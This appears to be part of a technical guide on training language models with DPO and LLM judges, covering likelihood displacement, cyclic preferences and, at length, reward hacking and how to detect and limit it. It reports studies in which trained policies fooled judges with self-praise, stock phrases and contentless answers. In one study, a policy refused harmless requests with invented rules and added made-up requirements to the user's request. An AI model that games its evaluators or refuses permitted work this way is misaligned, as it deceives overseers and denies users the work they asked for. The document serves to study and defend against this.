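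The offline policies were better than the online ones at telling which of two answers people preferred, but they wrote worse answers. Neither the greater variety of the online data nor the quality of the offline answers convincingly explained the gap. Offline training improved when the answers in its data came from a model close to the starting policy.

Lanchantin and colleagues varied the synchronisation interval while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A program checked the maths answers and a reward model scored the chat answers, so training used no prompted judge. Math500 is a set of maths problems. The chat column gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4o.

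| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 100 | 58.9% | unstable |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 10 | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Online DPO, *s* = 1 | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Synchronising regularly matters much more than synchronising at every step. The right interval depends on the task. An interval of 100 steps worked in maths but not in chat, where the 1,000 prompts ran out after about 32 steps.

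Online training also specialised the model. Training on chat alone lowered its Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0 percent. Training on maths and chat together gave 57.3 percent in maths and 65.6 percent in chat. A designer who has some games with real results could therefore mix them with judge-labelled situations.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that fresh answers explain only part of iterative DPO's advantage over offline DPO. They trained a separate preference model on the offline pairs and used it to label new answers over three rounds. This model was better at picking the best and worst of several new answers than a policy trained with offline DPO, though both learned from the same data. Training the policy on the preference model's probabilities as soft labels, without generating new answers,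 closed much of the gap and took 1.55 hours instead of 2.67. A judge that outputs probabilities could supply soft labels in the same way.

In the same study, the researchers tested the effect of poor labels. They flipped a share of the original labels at random, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, and measured how often its answers beat the starting model's under the true reward.

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | Loop, round 1 | Loop, round 2 | Loop, round 3 |
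|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 53.0% | 78.0% | 84.3% |
| 30% | 66.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% | 67.2% |
| 45% | 52.1% | 24.4% | 18.7% | 16.8% |

With 45 percent of the labels flipped, offline DPO learned almost nothing, while the loop made the policy worse in every round. The flips were random, but the preference model trained on them probably made consistent mistakes, as a prompted judge also can, and the loop reinforced those mistakes.

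Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that each sufficiently large batch brings the policy closer to its target, and that the improved policy writes more informative answers for the next batch. In their simplified model, halving the error requires about four times as much offline data in the worst case, but only a fixed number of additional batches with online training. The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If a biased judge's labels did so, the loop would converge just as quickly on the policy those labels favor most.

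A judge's accuracy may also change as the policy changes. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains a stronger model on a weaker model's labels, and warns that this may work less well online unless the weaker model is continually updated to keep up with the policy's new answers.

The case for fresh sampling is strong in chat and maths, provided the labels are reasonably accurate, but none of these comparisons used a competitive game.

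### When the chosen answer loses probability

DPO's loss depends only on how the chosen answer's log-probability changes relative to the rejected answer's. In the earlier example, the loss fell to 0.598 when the chosen answer gained 1 nat and the rejected answer lost 1. It would fall just as far if the chosen answer lost 1 nat and the rejected answer lost 3. Both answers would then be less likely, and the lost probability would go to other answers, which may be worse.

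Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They showed it by training models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent.

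The main cause they identify is similarity between the two answers inside the model. If the model represents them in nearly the same way, pushing one down drags the other down too. Razin and colleagues measure this with a score computed from hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model produces as it reads each token. With *H<sub>c</sub>* and *H<sub>r</sub>* as the sums of these lists over the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

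$$\langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \|H_c\|^2.$$

Higher values mean a greater risk. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the fall in refusals and worked better than adding a supervised term that directly rewards the chosen answer.

In online training both answers come from the same policy, so similar pairs are common. Two rent offers might be identical except that one names $3,900 and the other $4,100. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that displacement is especially harmful in maths and reasoning, because few answers are correct and the probability lost by the preferred answer is likely to go to a wrong one. The same problem arises in a game position with only one good move.

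Displacement does not always occur. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no substantial fall in the probability of chosen answers during online maths training, and adding a supervised term brought no benefit. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term from the start of training, and the chosen answers largely kept their probability, but the study did not test training without it.

Once a chosen answer starts to lose probability, it may not recover without intervention. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual answers over four passes through the data. Under DPO, 99.63 percent of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in every later pass. A modified loss, SquaredPO, reduced that figure to 4.21 percent by strengthening the pull towards the reference model when a chosen answer's probability falls.

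There are many such variants, but the evidence for replacing DPO altogether is weak. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 variants beat plain DPO after correction for multiple tests. A reasonable approach is to start with plain DPO, record the average log-probability of the chosen answers throughout training, and filter out similar pairs or add a supervised term if that average falls. An early check is not enough because the decline can come late. In *ACPO*'s (2026) vision-language experiments, the chosen answers became more likely at first and markedly less likely only after about 1,000 steps.

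The update can also reduce the variety of the policy's answers. Lowering the probability of a rejected answer tends to shift probability to whichever token was already the most likely. Lanchantin and colleagues measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens. In maths training, entropy fell sharply with online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO, and adding a reward for entropy did not reliably keep it stable. It fell less in chat training. This loss of variety may do little harm on a maths problem with one correct answer, but in a bluffing game the policy must still sometimes choose less likely actions.

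### Length and credit over many turns

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If an update changes each token's log-probability by 0.01 nats, the total changes by 3 nats for a 300-token answer and 0.3 for a 30-token answer. Length therefore affects the size of the margin even when the judge ignores length. A judge or reward model that scores long answers higher also pushes the model toward longer answers. In the chat experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, answers generally grew longer during online training, and the researchers corrected for length when choosing a checkpoint.

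Changing the judge's instructions can reverse the trend. When Guo and colleagues told their judge to prefer shorter answers, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40, and the answers were still better than the starting model's.

Long negotiations cause a different problem because DPO gives every token in the chosen answer the same weight. If the answer is a ten-message negotiation and the seventh message won the deal, training reinforces the other nine just as strongly, including any mistakes. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains research agents on pairs of complete attempts. It scores several attempts at each task and pairs the best two with the worst two, so each pair has one label for a long series of actions.

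With enough pairs, messages that made no difference should appear about equally often in chosen and rejected attempts, so their effects largely cancel. A designer can get a clearer signal from fewer pairs by starting both attempts from the same point in a negotiation and comparing only the next message. The judge then has to predict how the conversation will go, unless the designer plays out each branch several times and uses the results.

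### Preferences that form a cycle

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer one score, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, then A's score would have to be higher than itself. A judge can produce such a cycle when it compares answers directly, but not when it scores each one separately. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a judge that correctly picks the winner between any two moves has cyclic preferences.

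A panel of judges can have cyclic preferences even when each judge is consistent. Suppose one judge ranks three bargaining plans in the order A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. The panel then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one.

If all three pairs are equally common and the preferences equally strong, DPO's best fit gives the answers equal scores and the policy stays at the reference model. The online loop can behave differently because the current policy determines which pairs appear. When most answers are A, training favours C, which beats A. Once C is common, training favours B, and then A again. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated DPO failed to settle at the equilibrium in a small artificial game with three possible answers.

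Nash-based methods look for an equilibrium policy instead of the policy with the highest score. They treat training as a game between two policies, where each policy's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its answer, minus one half. The equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy. In the rock-paper-scissors example, it gives each of the three answers a third of the time.

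Many of these methods keep a penalty for moving away from the reference model. One is Nash-MD, which Winata and colleagues report is equivalent to an online version of IPO. The penalty makes training more stable but changes the game, so the resulting policy is no longer guaranteed to win at least half its comparisons. Other methods drop the penalty, but only the average of all their policies is certain to approach the equilibrium. The latest policy, which developers normally use, can keep circling the equilibrium.

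COMAL solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new reference model, and repeats. Liu and colleagues prove that no round increases the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy, and that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium. Refreshing the reference model is part of this solution, but only after each penalised game is close to solved. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, COMAL won at least 60.2 percent of comparisons against every other method they tested, measured by the same kind of preference signal that training targeted.

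In *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues use the previous round's win rates to predict the next round's. With this prediction, the average policy's distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/*T* after *T* rounds, compared with 1/√*T* for an earlier method. Multiplayer Nash preference optimisation (MNPO) extends the approach from one opponent to several.

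These methods solve for the equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are the judge's preferences, not the equilibrium of the poker game or negotiation that the policy is learning. If the judge prefers checking to bluffing 60 percent of the time, the equilibrium of the judge's game is to always check, and a Nash-based method without a penalty would train the policy never to bluff. To learn to bluff one time in three, the policy needs payoffs from the poker game.

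## How training exploits the judge's errors, and how to detect it

A judge that was accurate before training can become less accurate during training, because the policy's answers change. Each update makes the policy more likely to write answers that the judge overrates. The best evidence of this comes from reinforcement learning, mostly GRPO, on chat, medical and maths questions. None of these experiments used a competitive game, and there is less evidence about DPO.

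### Quality, bias and noise

A judge's score has three parts, according to Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*,

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon.$$

Here *r*<sub>true</sub> is the answer's real quality, *B* is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and ε is random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias term while average quality stands still or falls:

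$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[B] > 0 \quad\text{while}\quad \frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{true}}] \le 0.$$

Noise in the judge's scores gives training no consistent direction, because it is as likely to raise an answer's score as to lower it. Quality and the judge's bias both affect scores consistently, but training uses only their sum, so it raises whichever is easier to raise. Which is easier depends heavily on what the policy already writes.

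Suppose the café owner's policy opens 1 percent of its rent messages with a confident phrase and proposes a much better bargaining plan in 0.01 percent. Between otherwise equal messages, the judge prefers the one with the phrase 60 percent of the time, and likewise the one with the better plan. With a beta of 0.1, and under the same assumptions as the bluffing table, DPO multiplies the odds of each feature by (0.6/0.4)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 58. The phrase then appears in 37 percent of messages and the plan in 0.6 percent. If the designer refreshes the reference model and trains again, the phrase reaches 97 percent and the plan 25 percent.

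In this example, the phrase's only harm is to make the score misleading, and the plan eventually improves enough to match the score. The harm is greater when the shortcut replaces the content.

To observe reward hacking, researchers need a measure of quality that training does not use. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained a second reward model on its labels, optimised answers against the second model, and tracked both models' scores. Most later experiments follow this design, with a stronger language model as the reference judge.

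### Adding a known bias

Wang and colleagues deliberately added a bias term to the reward so that it would be visible. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the reward if the answer contained a single chosen feature. The four features they tested were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer within the answer, and a fixed layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following and medical questions, using Qwen3.5-27B for both judges.

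They counted hacking as starting at the step where the added reward and the feature's share of high-scoring answers had both passed set thresholds. Hacking occurred in six of the eight combinations.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instruction following | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
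| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means no association, and a value below 1 means good answers were less likely to contain the feature. Within each task, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher, though six runs are too few to establish this pattern firmly. A likely reason is that training reinforces everything in a good answer, including features that did not make it good. If the pattern holds for games, training would exploit a judge's bias toward game-theory vocabulary early, because players who use that vocabulary often do play better.

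The other two combinations, blessings in instruction following and layout in medicine, produced no hacking. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced these features too rarely for training to reinforce them.

After hacking began, the feature usually spread by at least 40 percent within 100 steps. The exception was the layout, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66 percent of the time even when told to, compared with at least 95 percent for each of the other three features.

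Hacking also made the policy less capable. On an instruction-following benchmark, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without the added bias, but between 23.7 and 27.3 after training with it. On the medical benchmark, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4, and 36.1 to 44.4. Two of the three hacked medical models still scored slightly higher than the model they started from, so an improvement over the starting policy does not rule out hacking.

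A benchmark that relies on a judge can fail to show any of the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares chat answers, the instruction-following policy that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, and the policy trained without the added bias scored 8.5.

### Predicting which loophole comes first

A designer who tests a judge before training may find several errors and not know which of them matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that training can reinforce an error only if the policy writes the faulty answer and the judge accepts it. They multiply the two rates to get a loophole's *exposure*, the number of wrongly rewarded answers to expect at each training step:

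$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}.$$

A loophole's exposure is *N* × *p̂* × FPR, where *N* is the number of answers per step, *p̂* is the share of the policy's answers that use the loophole, and FPR (false-positive rate) is the share of those answers that the judge wrongly accepts. With 256 answers per step, a loophole that appears in 4 percent of answers and that the judge wrongly accepts 60 percent of the time has an exposure of 6.1. One that appears in only 0.3 percent of answers has an exposure of 0.7, even if the judge wrongly accepts it 90 percent of the time.

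The experiments used maths problems, and the judges compared each answer with the correct one. Some judges accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a single punctuation mark or a bare statement that the answer is right. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 such patterns. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced them on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers), so they first fine-tuned it on examples in which each pattern appeared at a rate of 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent. They rotated the rates so that each pattern appeared at all three, and then trained the policy with GRPO.

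In the 36 main runs, which covered seven judges, the policy exploited a loophole in 12 runs. The first loophole it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but it had the judge's highest error rate in only 6 and was the policy's most common pattern in only 2. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, one with higher exposure and the other with either a higher error rate or a higher frequency. The policy exploited the pattern with higher exposure first in all six.

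A more accurate judge was sometimes easier to exploit. The study included a judge and a version of it that its developers had fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuned version was 97.9 percent accurate, versus 93.3 percent for the original, but it accepted a single punctuation mark on 63 percent of problems, versus 13 percent. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs and the original in one.

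Exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO compares each answer with others to the same prompt, so when most honest attempts fail, a fake answer that the judge accepts scores well above the group average. Early in training, such an answer carried about 2.6 times as much weight on hard problems as on easy ones. Choosing the best of eight answers for a DPO pair should have a similar effect, because in a difficult position a fake answer may be the only one with a high score, while in an easy position several good answers also score well. Difficult positions are therefore the first place to look for hacking.

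Exposure predicts only the start of the process. In several runs, the policy later replaced the first pattern with one that the judge accepted more often. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that blocked the first loophole, the policy exploited another one instead, and the rule delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps.

This evidence comes from one small policy with planted loopholes, but the check requires few resources. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 answers per problem set to estimate how often each pattern appeared. For a game, a designer could sample a few thousand answers, list the suspicious habits in them and test how often the judge gives each one undeserved points, though this would miss any habit that nobody had thought of.

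### Judges that reason before scoring

Many judges now write out their reasoning before giving a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, tested whether this protects training from reward hacking. The answers suggested that it does not, although it had seemed to before the researchers read them.

The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model that reasons before it answers. It scored about 164,000 chat answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used these scores to train smaller judges based on Qwen3. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give a score immediately. The main reasoning judges, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned first to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and then to match its scores.

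Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, all instruction-tuned) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 separate prompts but was not used to train them.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking by the end of training. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge while their scores from the reference judge fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent it either.

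With the main reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The judges' agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers had not predicted this difference. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's view of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
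| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Severe hacking |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Severe hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, without imitation of the reference judge | 86.0 | Severe hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | Severe hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below long reasoning |
| Reasoning, 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Very high scores |
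| Reasoning, 8B, long reasoning | 89.3 | Very high scores |

The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement but still led to severe hacking. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) also warn in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that a judge's accuracy on benchmarks may not match its usefulness in training.

The sudden improvement in the reasoning-judge runs came from a new kind of hacking. Liu, Yu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy and found that it consistently refused harmless requests, invented rules to justify the refusals, and added text praising its own response. The reference judge gave these answers high scores. Rewriting the judge's prompt several times, including adding rules against this exact behaviour, did not stop it.

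The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the experiment. On the creative-writing half of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model, scored 85.2 percent. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, the Llama policy scored only 39.1 percent. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on the technical prompts, about level with OpenAI's o3. This second policy had learned to add invented requirements to the user's request, and GPT-4.1 then marked down the other answer for not meeting them.

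The reasoning judges probably imitated the reference judge so closely that they shared its weaknesses, and a policy that learned to fool one could fool the other. Policies trained with reasoning judges that had not imitated the reference judge never got high scores from it, which suggests that imitation matters. The result also depends on the policy, since the two Qwen policies did worse than Llama on Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both date from 2025, and newer judges may be less vulnerable to this trick.

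In a card game, a refusal would be easy to spot because the answer would contain no legal move. Exploits are harder to spot in a negotiation. A policy could misstate the owner's instructions in its reasoning, and the judge might then score the offer against the wrong goal.

### What a stronger judge can reveal

When two judges do not share the same weakness, hacking makes their scores diverge. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, also scored the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent. By step 600 it had fallen to about 28 percent, while the training judge's score had climbed to 72. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

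The size of the gap between the two judges' scores is weak evidence that training is exploiting the judge's errors, because one judge may score more leniently than the other. But a fixed difference in leniency cannot make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might also change as the answers change, so they checked which rubric items the training judge had wrongly credited and how the answers had changed. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

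In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured hacking one rubric item at a time. At each checkpoint, they took the items that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share that all three members of a stronger panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend.

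Both training judges wrongly credited rubric items when the answer met only part of the item, when the required point was missing but could be inferred from context, or when the answer was merely on a related topic. The third item in the rent rubric is prone to the first mistake because it requires the reasoning to predict the landlord's reply and the offer to fit that prediction. A policy could learn to write the prediction and then make an offer that doesn't fit it.

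A panel that applies the same rubric cannot detect a fault in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel of three models to compare the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b against the starting model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, and only 9 percent was on criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content. A negotiation rubric that mostly lists tactics to use would have the same weakness.

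They also propose a check that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so it was a reasonable signal of when to stop training. The check can't detect a bad rubric, though, because it only measures how well the policy has learned the rubric.

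### Does this happen with DPO?

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, and offline DPO never uses a judge to evaluate new answers. *BiasGRPO* (2026) repeats the common view that this makes DPO less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning.

Offline DPO still deteriorates with too much training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of beta, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the policy moved further from the reference model, its win rate rose and then fell. In the runs whose beta allowed the most movement, the win rate often peaked after only a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated most, and IPO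 was the least affected of the three methods.

A formula from the work by Gao and colleagues fitted these results well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

*R* is the win rate, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks where log *d* = *a/b* − 1, and further movement makes the policy worse. Nobody knows the constants in advance, so a designer has to find the peak by testing checkpoints during training. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither DPO's loss nor the policy's accuracy in ranking pairs was a useful guide to the win rate.

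They attribute the decline partly to the weakness that causes likelihood displacement. DPO's loss compares only the answers in the pairs, so probability can move to an answer that never appears in the data. Online training can correct this, because that answer will appear in later batches and the judge can reject it. But if the judge overrates the answer, the new pairs will favour it even more, so fresh sampling doesn't stop the policy from exploiting the judge's errors.

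Newer studies of repeated DPO give mixed results. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model for three rounds, using the policy from each round as the reference model for the next. A reward model labelled the pairs, and they flipped 10 percent of the labels at random. The win rate, measured by a different model, peaked in round two and dropped in round three. Random flips don't consistently favor any kind of response, so the model can't learn to exploit them. The drop may therefore reflect accumulated noise, errors in the reward model, or both.

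*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), by contrast, found no consistent sign of reward hacking after several rounds of DPO with a reward model. Scores on tests of maths, general knowledge and truthfulness barely changed. These tests would reveal broad damage, but not whether the policy had learned to write chat answers that the reward model overrates. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) describes visible damage from DPO, with overlong answers full of meaningless repetition.

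A higher beta limits how far the policy can drift, but it may not be enough to prevent hacking. Liu, Yu and colleagues tried a similar penalty in GRPO, and it did not stop hacking. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) even reports that a higher beta in offline DPO led to more hacking in a later reinforcement learning stage. This is weak evidence because the experiment covered only three values of beta, and the penalty in the later stage changed along with beta.

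Online DPO with a judge is probably about as vulnerable as GRPO, since both methods reinforce whatever the judge overrates. DPO also uses only the order of two answers, so when they are close in quality, as is common in online training, even a tiny bias can decide which one is labeled better. It is not yet known how quickly reward hacking starts under DPO, or whether exposure predicts it.

### Signs to check during training

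A designer should save checkpoints regularly and test each one on the same held-out positions. Every sign below can miss some kinds of hacking, and most can also give false alarms.

1. **The judge's score rises while game results stand still or fall.** This is the most direct sign wherever games can be played to the end. It needs many games. Telling a 55 percent win rate from a 50 percent one takes about 1,600 games per checkpoint for an 80 percent chance of success. Steady results against the same opponents can also hide growing exploitability, because those opponents may never look for patterns. Nor does the sign prove that the policy is exploiting the judge. Dai and colleagues saw the same pattern in Leduc, where the judge had no influence on training.

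2. **A judge not used in training increasingly disagrees.** The important signal is the two scores moving in opposite directions. This check fails if both judges have the same weakness, as gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 did. A model from another family helps only partly, since Kohli found that judges from different families share many errors. The second judge should also compare some answers without the rubric. If the designer uses its scores to choose the final checkpoint, a further judge should assess the result.

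3. **Answers grow longer.** In the science runs by Yang and colleagues, every late answer reached the length limit. But longer reasoning can also be better reasoning, so the designer should check whether the judge still prefers the new answers over old ones of the same length. Many shortcuts do not affect length, and some reduce it. In the maths experiments by Lyu and colleagues, answers became shorter when a loophole took over, because the policy had stopped showing any work.

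4. **The same phrases keep appearing.** Wahi let an optimiser rewrite a model's prompt to please a judge, without changing the model itself. The optimiser learned to wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of the judge's favourite terms. With DPO, a program can look for this before the policy changes much, by counting how often each phrase occurs in chosen and rejected answers. If a phrase appears in 12 percent of chosen answers and 4 percent of rejected ones, even when both answers make the same move, the judge may be rewarding the phrase. Counting phrases misses habits that the policy words differently each time, such as praising its own analysis. It also misses repeated moves, so the program should count those too.

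5. **Late answers differ from early ones in ways that have nothing to do with the game.** Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches training logs for such changes, without access to the separate quality and bias scores. In six runs with known biases, its estimates of when hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. Two monitors that examined training in isolated steps missed three of the six cases. Each run had only one added bias, so a mixture of subtler ones may be harder to find.

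6. **A person finds something odd in the highest-scoring answers.** Reading the answers is how Liu, Yu and colleagues discovered a trick that their reference judge had rewarded. If 5 percent of the answers contain a trick, a random sample of 50 will include at least one 92 percent of the time. Readers will notice a strange refusal more easily than a plausible argument for a bad bid, so for strategic tasks at least one of them should be a strong player.

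Open-ended negotiations have no game result, but designers can still run the first check on invented situations with stated payoffs. They should mix these with real ones and write them in the same style. Otherwise the policy may learn to play well in the test situations and keep exploiting the judge elsewhere.

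## Ways to limit exploitation of the judge

No known remedy makes it safe to train against a judge indefinitely. In experiments, the most effective remedies give the judge new evidence, such as a known result, its own solution or a critic's objection. Adding more judges of the same kind helps much less. Nearly all the experiments used mathematics problems, because researchers could check the answers, and most used GRPO or a similar reinforcement learning method.

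### A stronger judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies with GRPO on school maths problems, using judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. Wang scored how far training had fooled each judge, from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means the judge accepted wrong answers no more often than at the start, and 1 means it accepted every wrong answer. The table shows the results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, which solved 33 percent of held-out problems before training.

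| Judge | How far training fooled it | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 21% |

Larger Qwen judges were harder to exploit, but across model families, size was a poor predictor of how well a judge resisted exploitation. Even the best judge only prevented a decline, and average held-out accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations of policy and judge. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters gained 5.4 points when Wang rewarded correct answers directly, so the judges were limiting its improvement. The smaller policy made no clear gain even with direct rewards.

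Testing a judge for specific errors is more useful than going by its size. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 84.7 percent of problems, while the newer Qwen3.8-27B never did.

### Several judges

A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that averaging several judges' scores helps when their errors average out to zero across judges. The policy trained on the average of *n* scores then approaches the best achievable true reward, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. If the judges share a bias, adding more of them only brings the policy closer to what the bias favours.

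Training can exploit such shared biases. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested a procedure very close to online DPO with a judge. Qwen3-4B, the policy, wrote four answers to each school maths problem, and the same model judged them without seeing the correct answer. The policy was then trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers, using DPO with a beta of 0.1. Zhou suppressed the policy's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. After training, the judge accepted 94 percent of answers, up from 72 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. DPO with an LLM judge is therefore vulnerable to reward hacking, though the outcome varies, and with a Gemma policy hacking appeared in three of five runs.

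Zhou then had judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families check the trained policy's answers, accepting an answer only if all three approved it. On average over three runs, this panel still accepted 65 percent of the wrong answers. When Zhou trained against the panel's verdict, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41 to 73 percent, and a larger judge not used in training also accepted more of them.

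Averaging scores had a similar result. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) averaged the scores of four models, including the policy itself. The reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, but accuracy eventually collapsed in the same way. *UMM-RM* (2025) points out that ensembles also take more compute to train or run. They are worth using against random noise, but they offer little protection from reward hacking.

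### Having the judge answer first

A judge that sees a plausible answer tends to accept it, even when it could have solved the problem correctly itself. Zhou found that telling the judge to recompute the answer made little difference, and it still accepted 71.9 percent of the trained policy's wrong answers. When the judge had to write its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2 percent.

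This works because a wrong answer passes only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. If the judge's answer does not depend on the policy's, and the judge accepts only exact matches, then

$$\text{false-positive rate} \le 1 - \text{judge's accuracy},$$

where the accuracy is measured on the problems that the policy got wrong. Zhou's judge solved about 93 percent of problems, which gives a ceiling of about 7 percent.

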